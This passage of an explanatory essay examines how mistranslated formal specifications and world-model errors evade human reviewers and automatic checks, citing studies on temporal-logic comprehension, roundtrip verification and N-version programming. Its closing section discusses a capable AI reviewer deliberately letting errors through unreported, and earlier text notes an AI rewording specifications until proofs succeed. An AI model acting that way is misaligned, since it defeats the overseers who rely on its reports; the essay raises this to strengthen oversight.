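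Proof search can make the problem worse, because weaker specifications are easier to prove. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 attempts to translate and prove safety specifications, and 2% of its translations are too weak. If it can prove all 20 of the weak ones but only a fifth of the 980 faithful ones, it produces 216 certificates, and 9% of them are for the wrong statement. The share would rise further if the AI could reword a specification whenever a proof failed.

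Something similar has already happened in mathematics, as Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount. Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, solved a formal version of Problem 124 from a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. This version was weaker than the question Erdős intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

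## Whether reviewers and automatic checks catch the errors

The weakened version of Erdős's problem was noticed only because its proof was suspiciously easy. A safety team would want its reviewers to catch such a mistake by reading the statement, but experiments suggest people are not very good at this.

### How well people read formal specifications

In one of these experiments, run at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023, *STL*) showed 62 adults a simple game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification in signal temporal logic, a language for saying what must happen and when. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win the game for the blue team, at least one would lose, or no plan could meet it. Each person judged 30 cases and earned a small bonus for every correct answer.

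Participants got 45% right on average, and scores varied widely. Half the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Most of their answers were right for valid specifications but wrong for those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A reviewer in the city could make the same mistake by approving the specification after imagining one epidemic in which the hospitals cope.

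Participants who were more familiar with formal methods scored slightly higher (a rank correlation of 0.28). The 13 who knew the subject well were very confident, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so their confidence would not indicate which of their approvals to trust.

Translating the formulas into English made no significant difference either, although participants preferred it. This is a difficulty for Dalrymple's plan, which relies on a language that experts can read easily. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers claiming that temporal logic makes systems easier to understand, and none had tested this on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

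Most of the participants were members of the public who had never seen this task, and an epidemiologist who has worked on a model for months should do much better. But trained people also find bad specifications harder to judge. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied students in applied logic courses and researchers who already knew linear temporal logic. In one task, participants decided whether a sequence of events satisfied a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers and found higher scores than in their own experiment, partly because this task offered two possible answers instead of three. Still, participants had more trouble when the events did not satisfy the formula, and in one round their accuracy in those cases was not significantly above 50%.

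The same participants made many errors when translating English into logic but did well when translating logic into English. This gives some support to having AI write the formulas and people read them. One common misunderstanding concerned "until". In linear temporal logic, "the schools stay closed until infections fall below 1,000" also means that infections will fall below 1,000 at some point. A world model that included this sentence as an assumption would rule out every epidemic in which infections never fall below that level, and a reader who took "until" in its everyday sense might not notice.

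Siu and colleagues summarise earlier research on the specification language Z. In that research, years of experience predicted accuracy better than type of training did. Trained computer scientists also fell back on everyday reasoning when a formula referred to real things, as nearly every formula in a world model does.

### Bugs in verified systems

Experts also miss errors in work they care about. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs, found through code review and testing, in three systems that run across several computers and have machine-checked proofs. Many of the bugs were serious enough to crash servers or cause similar harm.

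The bugs were all in the trust base, the parts that the proofs assume are correct. These were the specifications, the verification tools, and the unverified code that connects each system to the network and the operating system. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, and found none, so the proofs had worked as intended.

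MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, points out that a specification can be too weak or too strong. For example, it might omit the requirement that the system carry out each request at most once. A bank could then have a valid proof for software that sometimes makes the same payment twice.

The sixteen bugs in three systems show that ordinary testing can find mistakes that a proof does not catch, which is a good reason to combine the two. They do not give an error rate per statement.

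### Translating the statement back

In one automatic check, an AI translates the formula back into plain language so that the expert can compare it with her original request. The city's misleading specification might come back as "on every day, the chance that the hospitals are overwhelmed is at most 1%." A careful reader would notice the difference. But the AI might also guess what she meant and write "the chance that the hospitals are ever overwhelmed", which would hide the error.

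In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) automated the comparison. An AI translates a rule into logic, back into English, and then into logic again, and a solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. They tested this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The formulas initially matched for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law, and for 79% to 86% after up to three rounds of repair.

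However, the solver compares the formulas only with each other, not with the original rule. If the first translation is wrong and the next two are correct, the formulas will still match. The city's "each day" specification would pass this way. Amrollahi and colleagues accept that a match does not guarantee a faithful translation. A match may still be useful evidence, because a rule that is hard to translate once is likely to be hard to translate again.

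In a small test, one of them judged 25 translations without knowing which had passed. One of the 14 that passed had a detail wrong, compared with 3 of the 11 that failed. The other eight failures were false alarms, each of which would take up an expert's time.

Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, found that back-translation did only slightly better than chance. They concentrated on translations that lead a solver to the expected answer but do not mean the same as a reference formula. Back-translation scored a faithful translation above an unfaithful one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

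### Examples, counterexamples and trivial statements

People may find it easier to judge a concrete case than a formula. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that looks for inputs on which several AI-written programs give different results, then has the user choose the correct result. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they evaluated correctly rose from 40% to 84% when they used TiCoder.

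A similar tool could show the city's epidemiologist the earlier example, in which the hospitals are certain to overflow on one of 100 days, and ask whether this is acceptable. She would say no, and since the example satisfies the formula, the error would be obvious. But TiCoder finds such examples by looking for cases where the candidate translations disagree, so it would miss a mistake that they all share. The examples are also limited to what the model includes, so a model of Ebola without funerals will never produce one in which someone catches the disease at a funeral.

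Lahiri also describes a way to test a specification automatically. The specification should accept results known to be correct and reject deliberately spoiled versions of them. This test exposed the earlier specification that an empty list could satisfy. In the same evaluation, it found three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that human labellers had missed. For the city, a tester could take an acceptable epidemic and add an overflow on day 40. The mistranslation that mentions only day 100 would still accept the altered epidemic and so fail the test. However, the method needs correct examples, and the spoiled versions must resemble the mistakes that people and AI systems make.

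A solver can look for trivial statements without needing examples. It checks whether the assumptions can all be true together, and whether the conclusion would hold even without them. Given the contradictory immunity rules described earlier, the solver would find that no epidemic fits the model. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found many of their benchmark faults this way.

Running this test before comparing translations makes sense, because solvers treat any two contradictory formulas as equivalent. The test would not catch the "each day" specification, which is wrong but neither contradictory nor trivial.

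### Comparing independent translations

Another option is to translate the same sentence several times and see whether the results agree. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, a vote among five translations scored 86% on their measure, though on a different set of problems from the one used to test back-translation.

They did better still by training an AI to recognise unfaithful translations. During training, a solver compared about 3,300 translations with reference formulas and labelled each one. The trained verifier scored 96% using only the original problem and the translation. On other styles of logic, it scored between 64% and 96%.

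The verifier had learned to predict a match with the reference formula, which may differ from a reader's understanding of the sentence. On a set of disputed cases, Singh and colleagues also compared its scores with the majority view of a panel of AI models about what each sentence meant. The verifier reached 68%, compared with 78% for an ordinary AI judge.

*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) uses a hand-written grammar of English, rather than a second AI translator, to work out the possible meanings of a sentence. A solver then checks whether the AI's formula is equivalent to any of them. If the system can't finish the search, it gives no verdict. The verdicts it gave were almost always right, and AI judges and back-translation did substantially worse.

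The grammar provides an independent check because it doesn't depend on an AI's training data. But many sentences have several legitimate meanings. "Every day, a hospital has free beds" could mean that one hospital always has room, or that a different hospital might have room each day. Clark and Katz's method accepts either meaning, so it can't be used to determine which one the expert intended. It also works only in a simple logic without arithmetic or probabilities, so it can't check most of an epidemic model.

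### Comparing the model with data and watching it in use

Simulations can reveal errors in the world model that a reader has missed. If the model lacks the division by N, for example, anyone who compares a simulation with the case counts will see that something is wrong.

However, refitting the model can hide an error. Suppose an AI enters the weekly recovery rate, 1.4, into equations that use days. With β = 0.4, infections would shrink, which is easy to spot. But if the software then fits β to the early case counts, it will get 1.6, because 1.6 − 1.4 gives the observed growth rate of 0.2 a day. The simulation fits the data well, but R0 is 1.6/1.4, or about 1.14, and the predicted peak is about 8,200 infections instead of 153,000. An expert could catch this by noticing that the model's average infection lasts only 17 hours.

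Data can't reveal an error in the safety specification. Case counts may show how an epidemic is likely to develop, but the choice between a 1% risk each day and a 1% risk overall depends on what the city wants.

Some assumptions are easier to check once the AI system is running. Lahiri notes that software can test its own specifications every time it runs, although this uses computing time and catches an error only when something triggers it. The city could monitor the assumption that 5% of infected people need a hospital bed. If that is right, about 50 of every 1,000 infected people would need one, give or take about 7 by chance, so 80 would be a clear sign that the true share was closer to 8%.

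The warning might still come too late, because hospital admissions lag behind infections. A monitor also checks only the formal version of a rule. If it used the earlier mistranslated rule about opening schools, it would give no warning when schools opened while hospitals were full.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, already sells a product that combines several of these checks to test whether a chatbot's answers follow a written policy, such as an airline's refund rules. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) describes the process. An AI translates the policy into formal rules, and the customer inspects them, judges automatically generated scenarios and adds test questions. When the chatbot answers a question, AI translates the answer too, and a solver checks whether it follows from the rules.

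AWS advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy" and repeats the figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). The figure appears to refer to what An, Bayless and colleagues call soundness in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, which is 1 minus the share of all decisions that were wrong approvals. Their main test checked each of 563 answers three times, and the system approved an answer only if three AI translations agreed.

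| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Soundness | 99.4% (10 wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions) |
| Approved answers that were correct | 94.4% (169 of 179) |
| Correct answers that the system approved | 14.9% (169 of 1,131) |
| Decisions that were right, the usual meaning of accuracy | 42.4% (717 of 1,689) |

A system that rejected every answer would score 100% for soundness. An and colleagues acknowledge this and report other measures as well. They argue that a wrong approval is much more harmful than a wrong rejection, because a business can send a rejected answer back for revision or pass it to staff. That is reasonable for customer service, but someone who plans to act on an approval needs to know how often approvals are correct. In this test 94.4% were, so about one in 18 was wrong. The error rate would probably be lower in ordinary use, since a third of the test answers were deliberately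 unsuitable for approval.

Requiring three translations to agree cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10, and correct approvals from 317 to 169. If the three translations had erred independently, each at the rate of the single one, all three would have failed together less than once in the whole test. One likely reason for the ten failures is that every translation relied on the same formal rules, so an error in the rules affected all three.

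No expert had reviewed the rules in that test. An and colleagues studied the effect of review separately, using 62 test cases on an airline's refund policy. After several person-hours of work on the rules, wrong approvals fell from two to none, and the share of correct answers that the system approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. These results are encouraging but far from conclusive. Only 18 of the cases were unsuitable for approval, so a true error rate of up to about 15% on such cases could still produce no errors. The reviewers had also used some of the tests while improving the rules.

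The study shows how automatic checks and experts can help each other. Under the airline's policy, passengers who miss a flight get no refund, but a later section makes an exception for those the airline refused to let on board. The AI had translated both as strict rules, and the solver found that they contradicted each other. Another sentence offered a refund after a five-hour delay but didn't specify whether it applied to passengers who had still taken the flight, so a person had to decide what it meant.

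### How many errors remain

Suppose an AI translates 10,000 statements for a world model and gets 2% of them wrong, which makes 200 errors. A reviewer who catches 90% of the errors leaves 20. If a second reviewer catches 90% of those, 2 remain. But if the reviewers share some blind spots and the second catches only half of the 20, 10 remain.

In the earlier example, 500 of the 10,000 statements strongly affected the safety result. If the remaining errors are spread at random, the chance that all 500 are correct is:

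| Review | Errors left | Chance that all 500 important statements are correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 200 | Less than 0.01% |
| One reviewer | 20 | 36% |
| Two reviewers with shared blind spots | 10 | 60% |
| Two independent reviewers | 2 | 90% |

These figures may be too optimistic, because a search for proofs tends to favour statements that are wrong in ways that make them easier to prove. The figures also assume that the reviewer catches 90% of errors, and the capture-the-flag experiment gives little reason to assume this. If the reviewer caught only half the errors, 100 would remain.

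How much a third reviewer would help depends on why the second catches only half. If the remaining errors are difficult to see, a third reviewer might catch half of them again and leave 5. But if 10 of the original 200 are invisible to everyone in the field because all the experts learned the same mistaken assumption, adding more of those experts would never bring the total below 10. A reviewer from another field, or a different type of check, would then help more than a third epidemiologist.

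False alarms also take up time. If an automatic check flags 180 of the 200 errors and 5% of the 9,800 correct statements, experts will have to sort through 490 false alarms. After dismissing several in a row, they may start dismissing real errors too.

The best-known evidence on shared mistakes comes from programming. In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and using the answer most versions gave. If each of two versions fails on one input in a thousand, and the failures are independent, both will fail on only one input in a million.

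*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions from one specification. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that each version was extremely reliable, but several versions failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict. Working separately was therefore not enough to make the programmers' errors independent.

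Some advocates of the method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misdescribing it and stressed that it had tested only whether failures were independent. According to course material from the University of Washington, extra versions may still bring an additive benefit, but not a multiplicative one. This suggests that the row for two reviewers with shared blind spots is safer to plan with.

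Interest in the method has returned because AI makes extra versions easy to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes. But ten translations from one AI model all come from the same training, so they are probably less independent than translations by ten people.

### Stronger AI as a reviewer

A more capable AI may well catch errors that people miss, as AI systems did with the theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics*. An AI doesn't get tired after checking nine thousand statements, and it may cover more fields than any one expert.

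AI reviewers also have biases, and some are hard to predict. Amrollahi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to find which of the three translation steps had gone wrong. It chose the first step in 84% of the traffic cases and 96% of the wildlife cases. When they stopped telling it to check the steps in order, those figures fell to 9% and 16%. Using Claude for the diagnosis instead raised the final share of matching formulas to between 91% and 95%, so a reviewer from a different company can help. However, two companies' models may still have learned the same mistakes from similar data.

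*Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration* (2026) argues that a learned judge, such as an AI reviewer, makes the proof's guarantee probabilistic, and that even strong judges accept wrong answers too often to keep violations below 1%. A better judge would accept fewer wrong answers, but the team would still have to measure how often it misses errors like those in its own model.

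A very capable AI could also let an error through on purpose, which is partly why Dalrymple originally limited the modelling AI to roughly human ability. If people need a stronger AI to review the work because they can't find the errors themselves, they can't easily tell whether it reported everything it found. The team would then be trusting a powerful AI with the assumptions behind the proof, even though the proof was meant to make such trust unnecessary.

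The team can reduce this problem by asking the AI for evidence whenever it rejects a statement. For the "each day" specification, the AI could give the same example of a certain overflow. An epidemiologist can check that example in a minute, even if she would never have thought of it and doesn't trust the AI. When the AI approves a statement, it has no such example to give, so she must review the statement herself or rely on the AI's judgement.
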